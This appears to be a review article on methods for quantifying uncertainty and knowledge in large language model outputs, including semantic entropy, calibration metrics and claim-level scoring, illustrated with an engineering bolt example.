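# Frameworks for quantifying knowledge and uncertainty in large language model outputs

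## What it means to measure a model's knowledge and uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification for large language models is the study of how to express as a number how far a model's output should be trusted. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of writing to generate text piece by piece. Its prose is equally fluent whether the content is well documented or a plausible guess, so a reader cannot tell the two apart by style. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers, nearly all of which judge an uncertainty score by how well it predicts whether an answer is correct. In *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, presents reliable measurement of uncertainty as a condition for using these models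 in safety-critical work.

An engineer might ask a model which bolt to use in a joint under cyclic load, which rises and falls many times, as in an engine or a crane. The answer might recommend tightening the bolt to a high preload, so that the clamped parts take up most of the changing load and the bolt carries little of it. It might also give a nominal tensile strength of 1,000 megapascals for a bolt of property class 10.9, and cite a numbered clause of a design code for the fatigue check. Any textbook on bolted joints explains the principle about preload. The strength value follows from the name of the class (the 10 stands for 1,000 megapascals), and many tables list it. But few of the texts in the training data may contain the clause number, and a model can easily generate a number that merely looks right.

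### Token probabilities and sampling

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose the only candidates for the next token are two clause numbers with logits of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% at $T = 2$.

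The software around the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random, weighted by probability. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the random draw as the usual procedure. This draw is the main reason the same prompt gives different answers. With the two clause numbers at 73% and 27%, two runs would pick different numbers about 39% of the time. The runs would then continue from different text, so their answers could diverge further.

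At temperature zero there is no random draw, so in theory the output should not vary, but in practice it does. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order in which the chip adds numbers changes with the number of requests the server handles together, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The company's engineers also ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one graphics chip and got identical results every time, which counts against the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

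Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities vary between runs in four models small enough to run on a single chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The noise is largest where the model is uncertain, which is also where a score would be most useful. A single reading of a token's probability is therefore approximate, whatever it is taken to measure.

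### Knowledge, uncertainty and confidence

Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, complain that the literature treats "uncertainty" and "confidence" as interchangeable. They define uncertainty as the extent to which a model does or does not know about an input. Liang and colleagues distinguish the terms differently, in a way that is easier to measure. They define uncertainty as how widely the model's possible answers to one question vary. This spread has no right or wrong value, and anyone can estimate it without knowing the correct answer. They define confidence as a number given as the probability that an answer is correct, so checking it requires the correct answer.

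Knowledge is harder to define. Liang and colleagues record one working definition from earlier research, which counts a question as known when the answers sampled from the model are correct. A model that gives the same wrong clause number in every run does not know the clause, even though its uncertainty is low and any confidence derived from that agreement is high. A model may also answer with high confidence when a question has no determinate answer. Beigi and colleagues give the examples of the exact weight of a watermelon and the best-performing stock of the next ten years.

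It is tempting to take confidence straight from the token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $T$ is the length of the answer, not the temperature. The result is the probability that the model will generate this string of words, not the probability that the answer is true. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that reading it as the probability of a fact assumes that what people say matches what is true. People's habits in what they report are enough to make that assumption false. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

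Their main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates its training data will produce "heads" as often as writers do, regardless of the coin's actual odds. A model trained to give correct answers should assign "heads" a probability of 100%, because always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, while answering in proportion to the odds is right only 52% of the time. Neither model's output probability is the 60% that the user wanted. Present-day models are trained first on raw text and then on examples and rewards for good responses, so their token probabilities are a mixture of the two that nobody designed to reflect the facts.

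A model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so a fact with many natural phrasings can look less likely than it is. Semantic entropy handles the simple cases by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. It is less clear how to treat an answer such as "probably heads".

Wagner and Abend conclude that a user who wants a probability should have the model state one explicitly in its answer. Their conclusion is about what token probabilities mean, and one can accept it and still use them. Even if they don't give the probability that an answer is true, they can still tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Liang and colleagues note that simple functions of token probabilities remain the standard baselines in the field.

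### Why one score hides the guess

Suppose someone had the correct probabilities for the bolt answer: 99% for the preload principle, 95% for the strength value and 30% for the clause. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 28%, while the average over the three statements is 75%. An engineer can't tell from either number which statement to look up, so one who sees 28% may throw out sound advice about preload, and one who sees 75% may copy an invented clause into a design record.

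Token probabilities are also hard to interpret as confidence in an answer, because most of the tokens carry no factual risk. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens, of which 57 have a probability of 0.95 and the three that make up the clause number have 0.2 each. The product is about 0.0004, which is too low to be a plausible estimate of the chance that the advice is sound. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here. It would be 0.95 if the clause tokens were as probable as the others, so the score drops by only 0.07 even though the guessed clause number is the only part of the answer that needs checking.

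DNV calls this problem "information entanglement" and gives the example of a biography, in which a date of birth may be much more reliable than a claim about a lesser-known achievement. It suggests scoring the facts or claims in an answer separately. This takes more computation, and there is no agreement on how finely to divide the text.

### Knowledge gaps and inherent uncertainty

The bolt answer could also vary between runs for two different reasons. One is a knowledge gap, which the literature calls epistemic uncertainty and which better training or more information could remove. For example, giving the model the text of the code should remove its uncertainty about the clause number. DNV gives the example of asking a model whose training data stop in 2023 about the 2025 emission standards for shipping.

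Inherent (aleatoric) uncertainty remains no matter how much the model knows, because the question is ambiguous or has several valid answers. The engineer didn't say how large the load is or how many cycles the joint must survive. A 12-millimetre bolt may be right for one such joint and a 16-millimetre bolt for another, and knowing more about bolts wouldn't tell the model which joint the engineer has. In DNV's example, someone asks whether "this pump" is operating safely but doesn't give the operating conditions.

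The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how one frames the problem. Liang and colleagues take this point from earlier theoretical work, in which two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second is available. Likewise, if the engineer adds the load range and the required life to the prompt, much of the uncertainty inherent in the original question becomes something the model can get right or wrong. The distinction is still useful because it determines what to do next. The engineer needs to consult the code if the model lacks knowledge, whereas the model should ask the engineer for clarification if the question is ambiguous. Beigi and colleagues think the two categories are too coarse for language models and prefer to track uncertainty through each stage of training and use. Others have proposed formulas that split total measured uncertainty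 into the two kinds. However, there is little evidence on the inherent kind. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test a score against correctness, and only three test it against whether the question was well specified.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score has to pass two tests. Calibration is the match between confidence and results: of the claims given 80%, about 80% should be true. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, write perfect calibration as

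$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p$$

where $s$ is the confidence score. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin $b$ a weight according to the number $n_b$ of answers in it:

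$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $s_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The risk-coverage curve shows how useful the ranking is in practice by plotting the error rate among the answers a system keeps (the risk) against the share it keeps (the coverage), when it keeps the highest-scoring answers first.

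A worked example shows how these measures differ. Four models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and Model B assigns 70%. Model C assigns 90% to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. Model D gives the same answers as Model C but assigns half as much confidence to each.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate in the top-scoring half |
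|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30% |
| B: always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 30% |
| C: 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 10% |
| D: 45% or 25% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 10% |

Model A is overconfident by twenty points. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help someone decide which answers to check, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Model A also gives every answer the same score, so for both models the top-scoring half is a random half. Model D ranks its answers correctly, but its scores are badly wrong. Anyone with a set of questions whose answers are known can rescale the scores of A and D, which turns A into B and D into C. Rescaling can't turn B into C, because that requires information about individual answers that B's score does not contain.

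Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers that evaluate scores against correctness report only ranking measures, which don't show whether answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Studies also differ in how they judge correctness. Some require an exact match with a reference text and others use a second model to compare meanings, yet authors still compare the results.

When answers are sampled, a confidence score can predict either the model's expected accuracy on a question or whether one particular answer is correct. If the model names the right clause in six runs out of ten, its expected accuracy on that question is 0.6. But the answer on the engineer's screen is either right or wrong, so its ideal score would be 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues show that the two targets differ in practice. Among questions where a sampled answer was wrong, the model's expected accuracy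 ranged all the way from 0 to 1. They also prove that, for any set of scores, the expected Brier score against single answers exceeds the Brier score against expected accuracy by exactly the variance of correctness between runs. In the clause example, that variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and a confidence of 0.6 would incur this penalty even though it matches the model's expected accuracy exactly.

Whether to estimate one answer's correctness or the model's expected accuracy depends on the use. For predicting whether at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed, an imperfect estimate of Qwen3-8B's expected accuracy gave a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.15 for perfect information about one answer's correctness. But an engineer with a single answer needs to know whether that answer is correct.

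### What each method needs to see

Some methods, which DNV and others call black-box methods, use only the model's text output. They involve asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, or asking it to state its confidence. They work with any model, but repeated sampling multiplies the computation, and the confidence a model states is sensitive to the prompt and often too high. Grey-box methods also use the token probabilities to compute how likely an answer is or how spread out the probabilities are at each token. White-box methods require access to the model's internals, such as the activity of its intermediate layers. Most of them use this activity to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct, and this training requires labelled examples.

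Deeper access to a model provides more information in principle. The internal state determines the token probabilities, which determine the distribution over meanings, but Liang and colleagues point out that each step discards information that later steps cannot recover. Whether a given method uses the extra information well is an empirical question.

For many users, the provider determines which methods are available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities from their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning before it answers. Developers cannot switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models return no token probabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise instructs developers to leave out temperature and the other sampling settings. An engineer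 can still ask these models the bolt question ten times and compare the answers, but cannot control how much randomness goes into them. White-box methods require a model whose weights the engineer can download and run.

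## The view that agreement between repeated answers reveals knowledge

An engineer who doubts the clause number in the bolt answer can ask the model the same question again. If the model learned the number from its training data, it should give the same one each time, whereas an invented number will probably change. Suppose the model has no information about the number and picks evenly among five plausible clauses. Two answers then agree 20% of the time, but ten answers all agree only about once in two million tries. If the model instead generates one number with 99% probability, that number appears in all ten answers about 90% of the time.

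In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as the G12C form of the protein KRAS, and sometimes wrongly names the G12D form. In a blog post with the same title, their Oxford research group, OATML, treats whether the answer changes when the question is asked again as the key test for this kind of error.

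Agreement also suggests knowledge because there is usually one right clause and many wrong ones, so independent guesses rarely coincide. The method needs no labelled examples of the model's mistakes, so it can't fail because a new question differs from those examples. The argument weakens, though, as the model's guesses concentrate on one clause. A model that puts 95% of its probability on one wrong clause will repeat it in all ten answers 60% of the time.

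### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, named the assumption behind all such methods and tested it. Informally, the consistency hypothesis is that an answer which differs more from the others is more likely to be wrong. They turned this into three statements about the answers to one question:

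- **Sim-Correct:** correct answers resemble the other correct answers more than incorrect answers do.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct answers resemble each other more than incorrect answers resemble each other.
- **Sim-Any:** correct answers resemble all the other answers, right or wrong, more than incorrect answers do.

Only Sim-Any is directly useful to someone who doesn't know which answers are correct. To test it, Xiao and colleagues computed the similarity of each correct and each incorrect answer to every other answer to the same question. They then used a t-test to check whether the mean similarity was higher for the correct answers.

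They ran the tests on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into SQL, a database query language. The models, which included Granite 13B, Llama 2 70B and Code Llama 34B, gave 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. The main similarity measure was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both.

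All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, and the gap was largest for Sim-Correct. Single questions often gave too little data for a significant result, so the researchers also pooled questions into groups. They confirmed Sim-Any in 60% of groups of about five questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

Pooling answers from different questions makes the result harder to interpret. A group may contain an easy question, where nearly all the answers are right and alike, and a hard one, where most are wrong and scattered. Sim-Any can then hold for the group even if, within each question, right and wrong answers are equally similar to the other answers. The pooled tests are therefore stronger evidence that agreement shows which questions' answers to trust than that it identifies the right answer to a given question.

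All three statements also held less strongly on two of the SQL datasets for a model fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because fine-tuning makes wrong answers less varied. Sampling answers at a mix of temperatures strengthened the effect, though some of the latest models don't support this.

Xiao and colleagues used each answer's average similarity to the other 29 as its confidence score. The best version had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the tokens. On the SQL dataset Spider, the figures were 0.76 and 0.62.

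However, word overlap is a crude measure of agreement. "Use clause 6 for the fatigue check" and "Use clause 9 for the fatigue check" have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.75, although they contradict each other. "Clause 6" and "The fatigue check is in clause 6" give the same answer but score only 0.29.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. The 2024 version works as follows.

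1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. **Group.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if each must be true whenever the other is. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model judges entailment. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.
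3. **Sum.** The probabilities of the answers in each group are added together, then rescaled so that the groups total one. To avoid penalising long answers, Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, a correction that they say has little theoretical justification.
4. **Take the entropy.** For groups $C_i$ of answers to a question $x$, the formula is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

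When token probabilities are unavailable, each group's share of the sampled answers can replace $P(C_i \mid x)$. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting measure discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well.

Suppose the engineer asks for the clause ten times. Seven answers name one clause, in various wordings, two name another and one names a third. The discrete semantic entropy is

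$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. An entropy of 0.80 corresponds to about 2.2 equally likely answers. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even if they all named the same clause.

The figure of 0.80 applies to the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the answer on the engineer's screen names the majority clause or the one that came up once. The group shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 do distinguish between the answers, but they may be poorly calibrated.

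Grouping also requires judgement about which differences matter. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, some answers said a television service launched in 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the distinction probably didn't matter. OATML describes the opposite mistake, where the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" for a question about what encephalitis inflames.

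A question with several valid answers causes a different problem. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that semantic entropy is high when a model varies among those answers, so it does not distinguish diversity from uncertainty. If an engineer asks for a bolt size without giving the load, a model that alternates between two sizes for that reason can get the same entropy as one that is guessing.

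### The 2024 experiments on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models released in 2023: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary math word problems). They withheld the background passages that come with some of these datasets because the models made too few mistakes with them.

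Each model gave ten one-sentence answers at a temperature of 1, used to calculate the entropy, and one more at 0.1, used as its best answer. GPT-4 judged whether the best answer matched the reference. The AUROC values below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model sees its sampled answers and judges whether its best one is true | 0.698 |
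| Naive entropy: no grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on the model's final internal state | 0.687 |

The gap of 0.10 between semantic and naive entropy suggests that much of the variation in the models' answers was only in the wording. Semantic entropy also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The probe performed worse when trained on questions from a different dataset, which supports the argument for a method that needs no labelled examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its deficit may not persist in today's much larger models.

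These scores count every kind of mistake, including some that semantic entropy was not meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claim to arbitrary errors and exclude those that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were wrong. Such errors can be common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that agree in every sample are incorrect. The 2024 paper also applied the method to paragraph-long biographies, but only after splitting them into separate claims.

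### Grading similarity instead of sorting answers into groups

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that this makes "apple" as different from "granny smith" as from "house". Their method, kernel language entropy, replaces the groups with a table $K$ of graded similarities between the answers, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy of the table, a measure from quantum physics:

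$$\text{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, which take the place of the group probabilities in semantic entropy. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 0.69 nats for unrelated answers ($s = 0$) and 0 for identical ones ($s = 1$), as in semantic entropy. But it is 0.33 nats for two answers with a similarity of 0.8, such as a year and a full date might have. Nikitin and colleagues proved that their method includes semantic entropy as a special case, since a suitable choice of $K$ reproduces it for any grouping.

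They filled in the table by having an entailment model label each pair of answers in both directions, with a weight of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. They then spread these weights through the network of answers, so two answers also count as closer if both resemble a third.

The best version used ten samples per question and no token probabilities, and it beat earlier methods in most of 60 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.74 to 0.87 on BioASQ and from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. For Falcon 40B Instruct on Natural Questions, however, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

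The entailment model matters even more here than in semantic entropy. If one answer recommends a 12-millimetre bolt and another a 16-millimetre bolt, and the model labels the pair "neutral" instead of contradictory, the method treats them as partly alike and underestimates the uncertainty.

### Answers the sample missed

Ten samples may not include every answer the model could give. In the clause example, one clause came up only once, which suggests that others may not have come up at all. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. They often use the Good-Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind equals the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. Here that chance is one in ten. The Chao-Shen estimator uses this figure to correct the entropy, raising it from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

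*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured the shortfall in five small models by comparing discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with semantic entropy from 100. The ten-sample estimate was too low on average. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, the paper's correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

A more accurate entropy estimate isn't necessarily better at detecting wrong answers, because an error that lowers every score equally doesn't change their order. McCabe and colleagues found that an estimate of the number of distinct meanings, without entropy, detected wrong answers as well as or better than most of the methods they compared. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) presents an entropy estimator that had the lowest average error of those tested whenever there were more possible answers than samples,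 but a version adapted for detecting wrong answers came third. McCabe and Huang also note that no estimator can be unbiased in general. OATML, which is interested in detecting errors, considers about five samples plenty.

Counting answers doesn't help when all ten agree, because no answer appears only once and the Good-Turing estimate of the probability of unseen answers is therefore zero. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate this probability from the token probabilities instead. If the different answers in the sample have a total probability of 0.8, the remaining 0.2 belongs to unseen answers. Ordinary semantic entropy loses this information when it rescales the probabilities of the answer groups to total one.

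Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The five sampled answers are two spellings of George VI, "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". In one scenario, the answers have a total probability of 0.8. In the other, each is half as likely, for a total of 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are the same in both scenarios (0.625 for George VI and 0.125 for each of the others), so semantic entropy is 1.55 bits in both.

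Evidential semantic entropy uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory in which probability can belong to a set of possibilities without being divided among them. The method assigns the missing share to the set of all possible answers, and the probability of "queen elizabeth" to a set that contains Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. To compute the entropy, it divides each set's probability evenly among its members, which gives 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

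Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared the method with seven others on ten models and four datasets, using five samples per question. It won significantly more often than each of them, but mostly by small margins. On TriviaQA, for example, its AUROC for Llama 2 7B was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy. Among models trained to follow instructions, its advantage over kernel language entropy was not significant.

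The method can also give different scores to cases in which all the samples agree. When Falcon 40B Instruct consistently credited Charles Dickens with a character created by Wilkie Collins, semantic entropy was 0 and the evidential version was 0.47. But the evidential version was also above zero, at 0.28, for a question the model consistently got right. An earlier paper from the group, *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025), examined only the missing share, which doesn't reflect uncertainty between the answers that do appear.

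The method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with GPT-6 Astra. It also works only for short answers, because a long answer has so many possible wordings that each is very unlikely. The 60-token bolt answer discussed earlier had a probability of about 0.0004. Ten answers like it would leave more than 99% of the probability unaccounted for, even if they all gave the same advice.

### More samples in reasoning models

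Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first generate a long chain of intermediate steps, so each extra sample takes a lot of computation. Extra samples could also be less informative, since the model may already generate and discard several answers within one chain. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three such models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities.

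They compared agreement, stated confidence and the average of the two. Agreement, usually called self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is the number the model reports with its answer, averaged over those samples. If seven out of ten answers match and their average stated confidence is 0.9, agreement is 0.7 and the combined score is 0.8.

The tasks included 969 engineering questions, of which the models answered 71–74% correctly on average. The AUROC values were:

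| Samples | Agreement | Stated confidence | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.792 | – |
| 2 | 0.746 | 0.809 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| 8 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.873 |

Agreement starts out weak partly because two samples can only match or differ, so every question gets one of two scores. By eight samples it has just overtaken stated confidence, but that was not the general pattern. Averaged over the science tasks, agreement was still behind at eight samples, at 0.755 compared with 0.783, and it was also behind in mathematics and the humanities. In law, agreement was ahead, at 0.668 compared with 0.594. In a separate comparison using gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a much weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning, even with the same total number of tokens.

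The combined score with two samples did better than either score alone with eight samples, both on the engineering questions and on average across all three subject areas. The weights hardly mattered as long as neither was zero. The two scores were least correlated when there were few samples, which helps explain why combining them worked so well then.

These results are weaker evidence about open questions such as the bolt problem. Most of the tasks, including the engineering one, were multiple-choice, so the researchers could compare answers without judging their meaning. Two wrong guesses are also more likely to match when there are few options. Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, not calibration.

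Del and colleagues recommend taking two samples and combining the scores. On the engineering questions, the second sample raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.865, while the next six added only 0.008. Each sample requires a full chain of reasoning, which could be up to 60,000 tokens long in the experiments. Semantic entropy also requires computation to compare the answers. OATML estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much computation in total as generating a single answer.

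## The view that each claim or concept needs its own score

Comparing whole answers works well when each answer makes a single statement. Suppose ten answers to the bolt question give the same advice on preload and the same tensile strength, but each cites a different clause. No answer entails any other, so semantic entropy puts them in ten groups and reaches its maximum of 2.30 nats, as it would if they disagreed about everything. Similarity measures can err in the opposite direction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *LUQ* that such measures tend to rate long answers as similar, so the ten answers might pass as consistent even though every clause number is different.

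Researchers have scored the parts of an answer separately. Some score concepts collected from several answers to the same prompt, while others score claims from the one answer the user is reading.

### Scoring concepts across several answers

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, introduced a method whose name stands for Concept-Level Uncertainty Estimation. It works as follows.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the prompt several times. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct gave five answers at a temperature of 1.
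2. **Extract.** A language model lists the concepts in each answer, guided by one handwritten example.
3. **Merge.** The method pools the lists and removes duplicates. A small entailment classifier compares the concepts, and if two entail each other with scores above 0.99, the method keeps one of them at random.
4. **Score.** The same classifier estimates the probability $s_{ij}$ that answer $i$ entails concept $j$.
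5. **Average.** The uncertainty of concept $c_j$ over $N$ answers is

$$U(c_j) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log s_{ij}$$

CLUE's uncertainty score for a concept is 0 if every answer fully supports the concept, and it has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with four one-sentence answers about who founded Apple. All four name Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne but add different details. An earlier method that scores whole answers gave all four nearly the same uncertainty, between 0.81 and 0.84. CLUE gave the three founders an uncertainty of 0.004, the founding year 0.175, the iPhone and MacBook 1.629, and Wayne's sale of his stake 7.965.

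The logarithm makes the score very sensitive to a single answer that omits a concept. Suppose four answers support a concept with a probability of 0.99, and the fifth omits it and gives a probability of 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the concept's uncertainty is 1.85. A second concept that all five answers support with a probability of only 0.2 gets 1.61, so it looks more certain than the first concept, which four answers clearly state.

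### What the CLUE experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested whether uncertain concepts were less likely to appear in a question's reference answer. They used three question-answering datasets: ELI5-Category, whose answers are paragraph-long explanations from Reddit, and WikiQA and QNLI, whose answers are single sentences. The correlation between a concept's uncertainty and its support in a good reference answer was between −0.43 and −0.49. With an answer to an unrelated question, it was between −0.06 and −0.09.

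They then used the uncertainty to detect "hallucinated" concepts. CLUE had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88 on each dataset, averaged over questions, compared with 0.66 to 0.76 for the entailment classifier alone.

These figures are weaker evidence about truth than they seem. Wang and colleagues counted a concept as hallucinated if the reference answer didn't entail it. For example, the reference answer to a question about which county Farmington Hills is in describes the city only as the second largest in Oakland County, Michigan. If the model correctly added the city's population, that detail would count as a hallucination. The same classifier produced the uncertainty scores and the labels, so its mistakes could make the two agree. Wang and colleagues also left out concepts with intermediate label scores, which makes the task easier.

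Their human study has a similar limitation. For each of 100 questions, five online workers chose the more relevant of two concepts and the more relevant of two whole answers. CLUE predicted which concept most workers would find less relevant 91% of the time, while SelfCheckGPT, which scores whole answers, predicted the less relevant answer 58% of the time. But the workers judged relevance, and two answers to the same question are probably harder to tell apart that way than two short concepts.

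Some concepts also can't be true or false. "Missed opportunity for Ronald Wayne", another concept in the Apple example, is closer to a theme. Themes suit Wang and colleagues' other use for CLUE, measuring how varied a set of generated stories is, but an engineer checking a recommendation needs statements they can look up.

### Checking claims against other answers

LUQ, short for Long-text Uncertainty Quantification, splits each answer into sentences and checks whether the other sampled answers support them. For a sentence $s$ and another answer $r'$, an entailment classifier produces a raw score for entailment, $l_e$, and one for contradiction, $l_c$. LUQ converts them into a support score:

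$$P(\text{entail} \mid s, r') = \frac{e^{l_e}}{e^{l_e}+e^{l_c}}$$

LUQ ignores the classifier's "neutral" category, which is for texts that neither support nor contradict the sentence. It then averages the support scores over all sentences and all pairs of answers, and subtracts the average from 1. This gives a single uncertainty score for the question, though the intermediate scores show which sentences the other answers support.

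Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies written by six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They measured accuracy with FActScore, an automatic procedure that splits a biography into short facts and checks each against Wikipedia. The correlation between LUQ's uncertainty scores and accuracy ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. For Yi-34B-Chat it was −0.74, compared with −0.56 for semantic entropy applied to whole biographies.

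A variant called LUQ-Atomic asks ChatGPT to split the answers into short facts instead of sentences. This strengthened the correlation for all six models, to −0.80 for Yi-34B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair because FActScore also uses ChatGPT to split the text.

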